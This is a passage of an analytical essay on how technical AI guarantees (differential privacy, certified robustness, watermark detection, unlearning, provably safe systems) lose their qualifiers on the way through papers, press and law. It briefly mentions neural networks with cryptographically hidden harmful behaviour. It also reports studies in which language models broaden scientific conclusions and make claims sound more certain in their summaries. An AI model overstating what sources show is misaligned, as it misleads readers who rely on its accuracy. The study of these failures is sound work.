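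Yao anticipates the objection that the theorem covers only the worst case, and replies that a capable AI system will search for the worst case. But the theorem's worst case is the worst policy that somebody might ask a verifier to check, whereas the AI system would be searching for the worst input to a single policy. The danger of such a search is a good reason to demand a proof that covers every input, and that proof would hold however clever the search was.

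The theorem does matter when people can't choose the design. Yao also shows that someone could hide a harmful behaviour behind a cryptographic key, making it as hard to find as the encryption is to break. Anyone who downloads a large neural network from a stranger, or trains one without knowing what it has learned, may face a similar problem. The theorem and Murray's work on tampered image classifiers both support caution about such networks.

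Yao then extends the result from perfect safety to systems that may fail very rarely. The theorem applies only if the permitted failure rate is smaller than the system's smallest possible nonzero failure rate. With $n$ bits of input and all inputs equally likely, that smallest rate is $2^{-n}$. Yao claims that a permitted rate of one in a billion falls within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. This is backwards, because $2^{-n}$ shrinks as inputs get longer and is already below one in a billion at 30 bits. Four characters of text usually take up 32 bits, so the theorem does not cover this failure rate for a system that reads even one short word. Verification at that rate may still be hard for other reasons, especially if an attacker chooses the inputs.

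Another theorem states that safe policies have "measure zero", which means that a network with randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of being safe. A network with a single weight $w$ is a counterexample. Suppose it turns an input $x$ between 0 and 1 into the output $wx$, or into zero if $wx$ is negative, and any output above 1 is harmful. Every weight from 0 to 0.9 is safe, even if small errors push the input up to 1.1. Yao's proof sketch relies on a tiny change of weights that makes a safe network unsafe. Such a change exists at the border of the safe region, but at $w=0.5$ a tiny change leaves the network safe.

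Yao's own experiment also fits badly with the theorem. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372%) had less than a 1% chance of causing harm. This is a weaker standard of safety than the theorem uses, but policies that meet it turned up about once in 270 attempts, so they don't have measure zero. In any case, developers train networks rather than picking weights at random, and training produces abilities that random weights almost never have, such as recognising a cat.

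The share of possible systems that count as safe depends on how much safety requires. There are 65,536 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the 16 possible inputs of four bits. Yao assumes that only one of these is safe. If safety instead requires only a "no" on one dangerous input, half of them are safe. Real requirements lie between these extremes, and the theorem can't show where.

Several of Yao's narrower results are sound and useful. For any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all and fails on an untested input. A developer who learns only from real events would need about a million examples to see a one-in-a-million disaster. These are good arguments against relying on tests alone, and Dalrymple and colleagues use similar ones to argue for proofs. The overreading is to infer "no system is safe" from "no method works for every system", much as some readers take the theorem about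 strong watermarks to cover every watermark.

Yao reports that the core theorems are being checked in Lean. A successful check would show that they follow from their stated assumptions, but it could not confirm the claim about safety-critical AI, which goes beyond the theorems. In the paper's discussion section, Yao retreats from that claim, describing the results as "not a declaration of impossibility", and recommends, among other options, limiting an AI system's capabilities until formal guarantees become feasible. A system limited in this way could belong to the set that Yao had declared empty.

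## What the cases share and where qualifiers are lost

Yao's conclusion about safety-critical AI went further than the theorems before any journalist had repeated it. Overreadings commonly start this early. The table gives one overreading from each of the eight cases, the part of the guarantee that was lost, and the step where it was lost. The steps run from the method to its paper, a company's announcement, the press, the law and the reader.

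| Case | The guarantee | The larger claim | Part dropped | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified robustness | No change smaller than the radius alters the label, right or wrong | The radius is the distance to the nearest adversarial example | property | papers |
| Privacy budgets (Apple) | One record can shift an observer's odds only by a limited factor | Apple learns from users "without compromising individual privacy" | strength, unit | company announcement |
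| VaultGemma | One sequence of 1,024 tokens has limited influence | No document or user has too much influence | unit | paper |
| Unlearning | The result is close to training without the listed records | The person's information is gone | property | reader (expected, not observed) |
| Concept erasure | No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than a constant guess | The method erases the concept from every layer | attacker's powers | online summary |
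| Watermark error rates | At most 1% false positives, averaged over possible keys | The detector has "an exact false positive rate" | what the probability is averaged over | paper |
| Meaning of a watermark | A tool that adds this mark probably made or edited the file | AI generated the file | property | press |
| Provably safe systems | The system meets its specification if the world model is right | Breaking the rules would be "provably physically impossible" | assumptions | paper |

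In half of the rows, researchers made the larger claim themselves, though eight hand-picked cases can't show how common this is. Most of the cases lost qualifiers at more than one step. For instance, Google's product page extended VaultGemma's privacy claim from the method to the custom models that customers might train.

The missing condition is often the one that made the guarantee possible, so usually nobody knows how to prove the larger claim. Google protected sequences rather than people because nobody can label web text by person. LEACE has an exact solution because it considers only linear predictors. Watermark designers can calculate an error rate without collecting any human writing because they average over keys. Engineers can prove things about a warehouse robot only after replacing the warehouse with a model.

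### Failed guarantees and failed claims

In most of these examples, the guarantee held but the larger claim failed. For example, VaultGemma copied common passages, neural networks recovered attributes that LEACE had erased only linearly, and some watermark keys flagged too much human writing.

In other examples the guarantee itself failed, or never applied:

- Rounding errors produced misclassified images inside certified radii, because the proofs assumed exact arithmetic.
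- SynthID's Bayesian detector had a target of 1% but flagged a third of Python files, because they did not resemble the web text used for calibration.
- An unlearning method left clear traces of deleted images in a network whose loss was not convex, as its certificate required.
- Promotional material for the VIPER chip described a proof that nobody had finished.

VIPER lacked a complete proof. In the other three examples, an assumption was false, but the theorem that depended on it is still true. The only theorem with a counterexample was Yao's claim that safe policies have measure zero, which was not a safety guarantee.

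Testing a guarantee can reveal a false assumption, as Murray's search for misclassified images did, but not whether a claim goes beyond what the guarantee covers. Even if VaultGemma never repeated a random string planted in a single training sequence, that result would add no support to the claim about documents and users.

### What readers expect from differential privacy

Differential privacy provides the most direct evidence about readers, because researchers have tested how people respond to companies' and newspapers' descriptions of it. *I need a better description* (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2021) collected 76 public descriptions: 36 from industry, 30 from the media and 10 from academic work. Most did not specify whether a system was local or central, which determines whether a hacker or a court order could reach people's true data.

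The researchers reduced the 76 descriptions to six short ones, each with a single theme. They then asked 1,208 Americans to imagine that a group wanted their salary for a study of pay, or their medical records for research. Some respondents read nothing about privacy protection, while the rest read one of the six descriptions. All then judged whether their information could be disclosed in various ways.

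The table shows how much each description raised the odds that a respondent thought the information was safe, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks a result that would be unlikely by chance alone. The researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons, so one or two asterisks may be due to chance.

| Description of differential privacy | Safe from hackers | Safe from a court order | Safe from the group's data analyst | Safe when shared with other organisations |
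|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is the "gold standard" | 1.94* | 1.10 | 1.71 | 1.68 |
| It adds statistical noise | 1.96* | 1.21 | 2.40* | 2.22* |
| It allows useful analysis without compromising privacy | 1.60 | 1.05 | 2.06* | 1.69 |
| Apple and Uber use it | 1.86* | 1.04 | 1.99* | 1.19 |
| Joining involves "almost no risk" | 2.58* | 1.86* | 2.46* | 2.27* |
| A mathematical definition | 1.56 | 1.02 | 2.30* | 1.90* |

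All four beliefs are true of a typical local system and false of a typical central one. The sentence leaves out which kind of system is in use, so it informs some people and misleads others. Overall, respondents' expectations were right less than half the time for local systems and about half the time for central ones.

In *Models Matter*, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) tested explanations meant to clarify the difference between local and central systems. They interviewed 24 people, then asked 698 survey respondents five true-or-false questions about who could see their medical records. Respondents who read about a local system got about 1.2 fewer answers right than those who read about a central one, because many underestimated the local system's stronger protection.

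Some misunderstandings persisted even when the explanation included the missing condition. Four of the people interviewed saw diagrams of a central system, with hackers drawn on the unprotected side of a "privacy barrier". Two of them still said the barrier would keep hackers out. Other people compared differential privacy to a firewall or asked what type of encryption it used. The comparison with encryption is misleading because a file is either encrypted or not, whereas differential privacy comes in degrees.

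People were also poor judges of their own understanding. The correlation between how well respondents thought they understood and how many questions they answered correctly was only 0.085, where 1 would be a perfect match. A text that combined a short account of the method with the metaphor of a disguise made people feel better informed than an explanation from earlier research did, but they answered no more questions correctly. Only explanations with a table of who could see the data improved the answers.

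Both studies used American online panels and imaginary requests for data. Neither tested a description of an AI model, or varied the privacy budget.

### From paper to press release to news

The best evidence on how qualifiers disappear between a paper and the news comes from health research. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) took 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 and compared them with the original papers and the 668 resulting news stories. They looked for advice that went beyond the paper's, correlations presented as causes, and animal results presented as human ones.

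| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories, if the release exaggerated | Share of news stories, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Humans inferred from animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration, but much more often they repeated what the university had given them. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) point out in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* that scientists approve these releases. The comparison can't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated news, since press officers and reporters may be tempted to exaggerate the same findings. Still, it fits the VaultGemma case, in which the technical report mentioned documents and users but the press later left out the unit of privacy. The 2014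 study also used each paper as its baseline, so it did not measure overreading in the papers themselves, though it acknowledged that many already exaggerate.

### Summaries by language models

Many people now learn what a paper says from a chatbot. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without numbers, used the present tense, or recommended an action.

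One medical abstract, for example, concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were already taking metformin or insulin. A summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It omitted the dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, much as a privacy claim can omit epsilon and the unit of privacy.

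Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. When language models summarized the abstracts, the share was 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46% for DeepSeek, 65% for ChatGPT-4o and 89% for LLaMA 3.3. When the researchers told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, Claude's share fell to 24% but DeepSeek's rose to 87%. In a separate test on full articles, summaries by medical experts were not significantly broader than the originals. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the language models' summaries as in the experts'.

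Peters and Chin-Yee report that broad conclusions were 39 times more likely in LLaMA 3.3's summaries than in the abstracts, but this wording omits a qualifier, because 39 is an odds ratio. The rate rose from 20% in the abstracts to 89% in the summaries, so broad conclusions were about four and a half times as likely.

Their measure also fits technical guarantees imperfectly, because it treats a change from "reduced" to "reduces" as a broader claim, and theorems are already stated in the present tense. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to the loss of a probability in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They had five models reword single sentences from scientific papers and X-ray reports. One report gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for the X-ray findings, and a model's paraphrase presented it as the cause.

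Between 12.5% and 75% of the rewordings changed how certain the sentence sounded, depending on the model and the task. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. The changes could also accumulate with repeated rewording. A version of Claude 4.5 had made 20% of medical sentences more certain after one rewording and 40% after five. Another language model judged these changes. It matched the average human opinion better than a typical person did, but people agreed only weakly with one another, so individual verdicts are unreliable.

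Models can also err in the other direction. *CalBrief* (2026), a pilot test with 96 conclusions drawn from groups of AI papers, found that explicit rules for grading the evidence made the results systematically too cautious. None of these studies tested the leading models at the end of 2026 or measured how often summaries omit a certified radius or a privacy budget.

### Watermarks in bills and laws

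In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) examined how legislators handle technical conditions when they write about watermarks and other labels for AI content. They analysed 49 American and EU documents from January 2022 to early January 2025, of which 43 were bills or laws and six were guidance, briefings or similar documents.

Fourteen bills required AI companies to label their output, and all applied the duty to outputs in general. No watermark can meet that requirement literally, because some answers, such as the opening sentence of *Moby-Dick*, leave the model no choice of words. Researchers define a watermark as something a model adds when certain conditions hold, but the bills omit this qualifier.

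Only two of the 14 bills that required a hidden mark mentioned any way of detecting it. Read literally, the other 12 would allow a mark that nobody could find. Fábrega and colleagues found only one technical property, robustness, in the 43 documents. Ten mentioned it, usually in broad terms, such as an Illinois bill that required marks to be "permanent or unable to be easily removed". None of the 43 mentioned a false positive rate. This count slightly understates what the EU's AI Act requires, because the Act also asks for marking to be "reliable", though it gives no figure.

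Governments already had the missing information. A European Parliament briefing from 2023 warned that detectors produce false accusations and that people can forge a watermark. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST listed the weaknesses of five techniques for hidden marks. Fábrega and colleagues compared the 43 documents but did not trace who read what, so they can't show whether legislators ignored these warnings or never saw them. Some legislators may have meant to leave the details to experts, since ten of the documents called for government agencies to develop standards.

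The sample is mostly American, and 36 of the 43 bills failed. It also ends before the EU's Code of Practice, which does require companies to provide detectors and measure their error rates.

### Why the qualifiers go missing

One explanation is that words such as "private", "certified" and "safe" have everyday meanings that involve no numbers. The survey by Cummings and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Its "gold standard" description gave no method or privacy budget, yet it raised people's confidence that hackers could not get their data. But everyone who read a description also read that the data collector wanted to reduce "the intrusion into personal privacy", and the comparison group read neither. The survey therefore can't separate the effect of the word "privacy" from that of reassurance in general. An experiment could separate them by giving the same method a neutral name.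 The explanation is still an inference for "certified" and "provably safe".

There is better evidence that specialists and other readers fill in a missing qualifier differently. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees. When a conclusion had no qualifier, as in "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", laypeople thought it applied more widely and was more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings. A scientist may therefore leave out a condition, assuming readers will supply it, as Zhang and colleagues did when they stopped writing "strong" before "watermark". The conclusions came from psychology and medicine, so applying the result to technical guarantees is again an inference, but a fairly safe one.

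Incentives are a more familiar explanation, and a company that sells a private model has an obvious incentive to exaggerate. But the evidence that exaggeration increases news coverage is weak. In the 2014 study of press releases, 59% of those with exaggerated advice led to coverage, compared with 52% of the others. The figures were 57% and 50% for causal claims, and 50% and 43% for animal research. Each gap is about seven points and could be due to chance, so exaggeration may increase coverage modestly or not at all. Press officers may still exaggerate because they believe it works.

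Caveats did not seem to deter journalists either. They covered 69% of releases that qualified a causal claim and 51% of those that did not, although few releases had such caveats. Causal overstatements in press releases later became less common (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*). This suggests that some exaggeration is a habit people can change, but the timing alone doesn't show what caused the fall.

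None of this measures what AI companies gain. In the second survey by Cummings and colleagues, no description of differential privacy made people significantly more willing to share their data. An earlier study found an increase, but it used longer descriptions and excluded people who repeatedly failed to understand them. Commercial incentives also can't directly explain why language models broaden conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones.

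Readers may also drop qualifiers because they have to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to share a medical record. In their first survey, Cummings and colleagues told 1,216 people that the risk of a particular leak was zero, about the same as the risk of a break-in to their bank account (low), or higher (high). Among those who worried about the police obtaining their data, the odds of agreeing to share doubled when the risk was zero. Reducing it from high to low made no detectable difference. The same was true of people who worried that the group would pass their data to other organisations. But among those who worried about hackers, the odds were 1.9 times as high at low risk and three times as high at zero.

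People therefore treat some risks as all or nothing, even when they know the size of the risk. This is direct evidence about how they use a qualifier, but it doesn't show that they forget it or leave it out when repeating a claim. Experts also face pressure to give a simple answer. Smart and colleagues assumed a small privacy budget and told readers of their local explanation that outsiders "will not be able to see your information". They acknowledge that this makes a matter of degree look like a yes or no.

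## Rules that would keep the qualifiers attached

A company can usually advertise a privacy budget without stating its unit and face no consequences. Several proposals would change that, and they differ mainly in who has to do the work.

| Proposal | Who does the work | Part of the guarantee it could restore |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry | the company | unit, strength, assumptions |
| Guidelines for evaluating claims | the buyer | whatever the vendor agrees to disclose |
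| Standard label | the company | unit, strength |
| Detector that can report "inconclusive" | the company that runs it | property, set of inputs |
| Safety case | the developer and a reviewer | assumptions, attacker's powers |
| Outside audit | an auditor with access | system covered |
| Law against deceptive claims | a regulator | any part whose absence misleads buyers |

### A public registry of privacy budgets

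Dwork and colleagues wanted entries in their proposed Epsilon Registry to give much more than epsilon. A company would state the unit of privacy, the budget for each unit, how fast a person's total grows over time (the "burn rate"), and when it stops using the data. It would also have to justify these choices. In one of their examples, a film recommendation service whose budget covers a single viewing can hide whether someone watched a particular film, but not a taste for pornography that runs through the whole viewing history. An entry from Apple with the unit and the burn rate would have supplied most of what Tang and colleagues had to find by decompiling the software.

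Dwork and colleagues doubted that companies would volunteer such details, so they recommended a law requiring disclosure. A vague promise is safer for a company, which has to keep a precise statement up to date and can be liable if its practice departs from it.

The registries proposed or built since then are voluntary. OpenDP runs one, and Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, drafted a plan for NIST to host one. The group was still revising the plan in March 2026, according to OpenDP's *References and resources*.

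The draft sorts entries into three tiers by how much they disclose. A Tier 1 entry gives basics such as the product's name and purpose, but can leave out epsilon. Tier 2 adds epsilon, the unit of privacy, and whether the system is local or central. Tier 3 adds more detail, including anything the company releases without protection. In Apple's case, that would have included which features a person used. Altman and colleagues warn that the tiers measure openness, not quality, but a company with a Tier 1 entry could still advertise that its product is "in the NIST registry".

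Every claim in an entry needs a stated basis, such as a peer-reviewed paper or a signed statement from the company. Altman and colleagues acknowledge that all of these bases are attestations, and they don't expect the registry to review code. An entry can therefore restore a missing qualifier but can't show that the qualifier is true.

They hope that comparisons will push companies towards stronger protection, but comparisons could also weaken it. A company that finds its competitors using a privacy budget of 10 may decide that 10 is normal. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2024) reports that many large deployments ended up with budgets that provide "little if any meaningful privacy". Cummings and Desfontaines also worked on the NIST draft.

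There is little evidence yet about which effect is stronger. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) reports interviews with 16 practitioners who had tried out a registry. Such interviews can show what practitioners think of a registry, but not whether it leads to smaller budgets or more careful advertising.

### Guidelines for buyers and a label for everyone

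NIST's guidelines on differential privacy leave buyers to check vendors' claims, and NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that identifying anyone in a database will be impossible. In the final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) arrange the factors a buyer should check in a pyramid and describe common hazards. Their presentation for NIST stresses that evaluating a guarantee means considering all its aspects, so a buyer who follows the advice will ask about more than epsilon, though the vendor doesn't have to answer.

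A standard label would give every reader the same facts without their having to ask. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *We Need a Standard*, interviewed 12 experts about what a label for differential privacy should contain, and grouped the answers into nine categories:

1. privacy parameters, such as $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$
2. the unit of privacy
3. how accurate the results are
4. the mechanism that adds the noise
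5. technical settings, such as the clipping limit in DP-SGD
6. whether the system is local or central
7. the results of attacks on the system
8. an interpretation of the guarantee, such as how often an observer would guess wrongly
9. other details, such as the purpose of the release and the software used

Seven of the experts thought people often overlook the unit of privacy. One called it "the one technical thing I would like the general public to understand".

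The experts agreed less about what counts as a good value. Their suggestions for a normal epsilon ran from 0.001 to 20. One considered anything above 10 "basically no privacy", while another would accept 20 for complicated data. For $\delta$, one expert suggested $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of records. In a database of a million people that is 1/1000, which would allow the release of about a thousand complete records.

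Such disagreement is a common objection to standard labels, but it applies mainly to labels that grade the values. Four experts wanted the label to translate numbers into ranges or symbols, such as high, medium and low. If the designers took those ranges from the experts' own suggestions, a label could give a worthless $\delta$ a good grade. A label that prints the number and the unit doesn't require anyone to agree on a threshold.

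Support for the format is also weaker than it looks. Eleven experts welcomed standard contents, and ten favoured a label with a simple top layer and a technical layer beneath. But the interviewers had proposed both ideas, and all the experts work on differential privacy. Dibia and colleagues did not show a label to members of the public.

The experts may also have given too little weight to the public's need to know whether a system is local or central. Only three discussed how important it is to tell people this, although all three rated it very important. The surveys of ordinary readers found widespread confusion about the difference.

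### What better explanations can change

Critics of labels say that hardly anyone reads them. Dibia and colleagues cite research showing that Apple's privacy labels for apps can be hard to find and are sometimes misleading. A label could also reassure people who never read it. Dwork and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the mere presence of a privacy policy made people more likely to buy from a website, even though a bad actor can easily post one.

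Tests give some reason to think that explanations help the people who read them. In the studies that Dibia and colleagues review, illustrations and animations significantly improved people's understanding of the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Numerical statements of risk could also help, but people less comfortable with numbers often didn't fully understand them. Metaphors, such as a blurred photograph, improved understanding but also caused misinterpretations. A label for the public should therefore probably leave out metaphors and include a table showing who can see the data, the format that worked best in the tests by Smart and colleagues.

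In these experiments, researchers showed an explanation to people who had agreed to take part. It is harder to know whether someone installing an app would open the label, or remember its conditions a week later.

A label or registry entry can be useful even if only specialists read it. Dwork and colleagues conceded that the public might find their registry incomprehensible, but expected experts to use it to expose companies whose privacy budgets protect almost nobody. The Apple case suggests this can work, since five researchers' calculations were enough to bring Apple's privacy budget to the press's attention.

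### Detectors that can answer "inconclusive"

A watermark detector with two possible answers gives one of them even when the evidence is weak. Delbianco and colleagues propose a third answer and separate limits for two types of error. They suggest a limit of 1% for false attribution (reporting a company's watermark in a text that doesn't contain it) and 10% for false exclusion (ruling out a watermark that is there). The first limit is stricter because false attribution can lead to a false accusation.

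Their detector calculates two p-values for a text $x$ with the score $s(x)$. The first, $p_0$, is the usual calibrated p-value, which compares the text with others known to be unmarked. The second compares it with $n_1$ texts known to be marked:

$$p_1=\frac{1+\text{number of marked texts scoring at most } s(x)}{n_1+1}$$

If $p_0$ is 1% or less, the score is too high for an unmarked text. If $p_1$ is 10% or less, it is too low for a marked one. With 999 texts of each kind, three results might look like this:

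| Unmarked texts with at least this score | Marked texts with at most this score | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ($p_0=0.6\%$) | 300 ($p_1=30.1\%$) | watermark supported |
| 40 ($p_0=4.1\%$) | 200 ($p_1=20.1\%$) | inconclusive |
| 200 ($p_0=20.1\%$) | 60 ($p_1=6.1\%$) | watermark not supported |

A text that fits neither group also gets an "inconclusive" result, with a warning that the company may have changed its model or that someone may have attacked the watermark.

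The rules would also standardize the report's wording. "Supported" would refer to one company's watermark, and "not supported" wouldn't mean a person wrote the text. The report would name the versions of the model and the detector, the key period, and the kind of text used for calibration. It could never present a score as "the probability that AI wrote this". These rules would restore the kind of qualifier that journalists dropped when they changed "made or edited" to "generated".

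Delbianco and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation. For marked texts of about 1,600 tokens, the detector returned "supported" 87.7% of the time when the text was unedited, but only 3.3% when an editor had replaced 40% of the tokens. "Inconclusive" results rose from 12.3% to 87.9%. The EU's Code of Practice requires a watermark on texts longer than 200 tokens. At that length, with a tenth of the tokens replaced, the detector returned "supported" for only 23.9% of marked texts and "inconclusive" for about two thirds. Adding "inconclusive" as a third answer makes the detector less useful for short texts, but it lets readers see when evidence is lacking.

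These results depend on calibrating with texts that have been edited as much as the text being tested. When the simulated editor replaced 15% of the tokens but the calibration texts were unedited, the detector wrongly excluded between 80% and 99.8% of marked texts. Delbianco and colleagues would therefore keep a separate calibration group for each level of editing, and answer "inconclusive" for any text outside these groups. But a teacher with a disputed essay doesn't know how much of it somebody rewrote, and choosing a group after seeing the score would void the guarantee. It would be more cautious to report "not supported" only if the score is too low for a marked text by the standard of every group. That would keep false exclusions within the limit for all the levels covered, but produce even more inconclusive results.

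The simulation replaced random tokens in artificial text, so it doesn't show how the detector would perform on real paraphrases or translations. Delbianco and colleagues point out that the Code gives companies a reason not to improve their detectors, because it lets them restrict access to unreliable ones.

The same approach can work for individual sentences in a report. Suppose a language model summarises customers' private messages under differential privacy and writes, "Users frequently discuss medication side effects." The privacy guarantee protects each customer's message, but a reader can't tell whether half the customers mentioned side effects or almost none. *PrivCert* (Takahashi and Hiraoka, 2026) proposes releasing a sentence only if enough of the records support it. The program adds noise to the share of supporting records, subtracts a safety margin, and drops the sentence if the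 result is below a chosen threshold.

With 10,000 records, 50 candidate sentences, a total budget of 1 and a threshold of 10%, the formula gives a sentence supported by fewer than 10% of the records at most a 5% chance of release, and one supported by 12.3% or more at least a 95% chance. But the 5% applies to each sentence separately. If all 50 candidates lacked support, two or three could still get through on average, so calling the whole summary "95% reliable" would be an overreading. The certificate also covers only the original statement, so an editor who changes "frequently" to "usually" may need a new one.

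### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore operators. Some AI researchers and companies now want developers to write them for advanced models.

The method can be useful for narrow guarantees because it forces the writer to connect the theorem to the larger claim. Suppose the hospital that wanted to hide patients' chest tubes decides to publish its X-ray representations after applying LEACE. Its safety case might look like this:

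- Claim: nobody can use the representations to work out who had a chest tube.
- Evidence: on the data used to fit LEACE, no linear predictor does better than a constant guess.
- Assumption 1: the same is true for new patients.
- Assumption 2: outsiders will use only linear predictors.
- Assumption 3: outsiders don't already know the diagnosis.

A reviewer would probably reject the second assumption at once, since anyone can train a neural network. The hospital would then have to narrow its claim or keep the representations to itself. A reviewer would not have found this problem from the theorem alone, because the theorem is true no matter who receives the data.

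A safety case can also create false confidence, since its writer decides which assumptions to list. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. A proof could encourage the same attitude if reviewers treat it as settling whether a system is safe. It is therefore important that the reviewer is independent and willing to reject the case.

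### Audits of the deployed system

None of these documents can establish that a company runs the system it describes. For that, somebody has to examine the deployment.

In the cases here, which are selected successes, outside examiners found facts that the companies' or designers' own descriptions had left out. Tang and colleagues found Apple's budgets in its software, and Brock and Hunt established how much of the VIPER chip anyone had proved.

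Watermarks are harder to audit because the key and the detector stay on the company's servers. Nemecek and colleagues want auditors to examine the watermark's strength, its performance in different languages and kinds of text, the calibration of the detector, and the handling of keys. Languages matter because non-native speakers may rely more on AI to help them write, a concern OpenAI raised in 2024. Nemecek and colleagues found no company that had published separate results for such groups.

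An audit can be overread too. Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues stress that one failed attack on a private system doesn't show that other attacks would fail, so a company shouldn't advertise a passed attack test as proof of privacy. One of the experts whom Dibia and colleagues interviewed worried that such tests could become "privacy theater", because they often measure average risk and may miss the worst case. An auditor of differential privacy also needs to check the code and the accounting.

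The result applies only to the version the auditor examined. A new key can change a watermark detector's error rate, and a new model can change how strongly the watermark appears. Delbianco and colleagues would treat any significant change to the model, the detector or the calibration as a new version, and their certificate would carry a date and a version number. This would prevent a company from quoting last year's audit for this year's product, but it would also make auditing a recurring expense, which would be hardest on small companies.

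### Law against deceptive claims

Regulators can act after a company drops a qualifier. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its AI detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that it was only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. The FTC alleged that the model had been trained to classify only academic writing effectively, a limit the advertisement left out.

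The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about the detector's effectiveness unless it already has reliable evidence for them. This moves the burden of proof to the company. But the order binds only Workado, and one settlement can't show whether other companies became more careful.

The case was also relatively easy, because a test could show that the number was wrong. Many overreadings in AI safety start from a correct number. US law can cover some of these, because an advertisement can be deceptive if it leaves out something important, even when every word is true. A regulator would still have to show that the omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The survey evidence on differential privacy could help, because it shows what people inferred from real descriptions.

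Strict enforcement might favour companies that offer no guarantee. An expert can check the claim "epsilon is 2 for each sequence", and a regulator can punish the company if it is false, but "private by design" is much harder to refute. Dwork and colleagues foresaw that some companies might avoid the term "differential privacy", and a rule that applied only to companies using the term would encourage this.

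One solution is to require any company that uses the everyday word "private" to describe a model to name the guarantee behind the word, with its unit and strength, or state that there is none. A vendor with a weak guarantee would then look better than a vendor with none, as it should. The rule would need an exception for protections that differential privacy doesn't measure, such as keeping data on the user's phone.

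### Three claims rewritten

Claims can include qualifiers and still be short, although companies and journalists often object that they have no room for them. The left column below contains phrases from a technical report, a research paper and a news headline, and the right column adds the qualifiers.

| Published claim | Version with its essential qualifiers |
|---|---|
| VaultGemma can learn without being "overly influenced by any single document or user's data" | Any one 1,024-token sequence in VaultGemma's pretraining data can change the odds of an output by at most a factor of 7.4. Text that fills or recurs in several sequences gets less protection. |
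| A watermark test provides "an exact false positive rate" | Averaged over possible keys, the test wrongly flags about 1% of unmarked texts. The rate for a particular key can be higher. |
| Claude's proofs "Verify 123 Open Source Libraries" | Claude proves that test programs for 123 open-source libraries won't crash on inputs under 64 MB |

The first version omits $\delta$, which is about one in nine billion. The second omits the assumption that the numbers derived from the key behave as if random. The third omits the model of the processor, the single thread, and the patches Claude made to some of the code.

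A long list of caveats can hide the one that matters. A reasonable test for including a condition is whether knowing it would change what the reader does. Somebody with years of forum posts might feel safe after reading the original claim about VaultGemma, but not after learning that the budget covers one sequence. Hardly anyone would change their mind on learning the value of $\delta$. For the libraries, a newspaper reader doesn't need to know about the processor, but an engineer who runs the code on an Intel chip does, so that condition belongs in the first paragraph of the technical announcement.

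The position of the qualifier also matters. VaultGemma's technical report defined the unit of privacy, but not next to the larger claim. A qualifier in the same sentence as the claim is harder to lose because anyone quoting the sentence has to delete it deliberately, though a language model paraphrasing the sentence could still drop it.

Researchers could easily test the rewritten claims. They could show one group the original sentence about VaultGemma and another group the new one, then ask both whether the guarantee protects a person whose posts fill a hundred sequences. A second experiment could ask journalists, other people and chatbots to summarise each version, and count how many summaries include the word "sequence".
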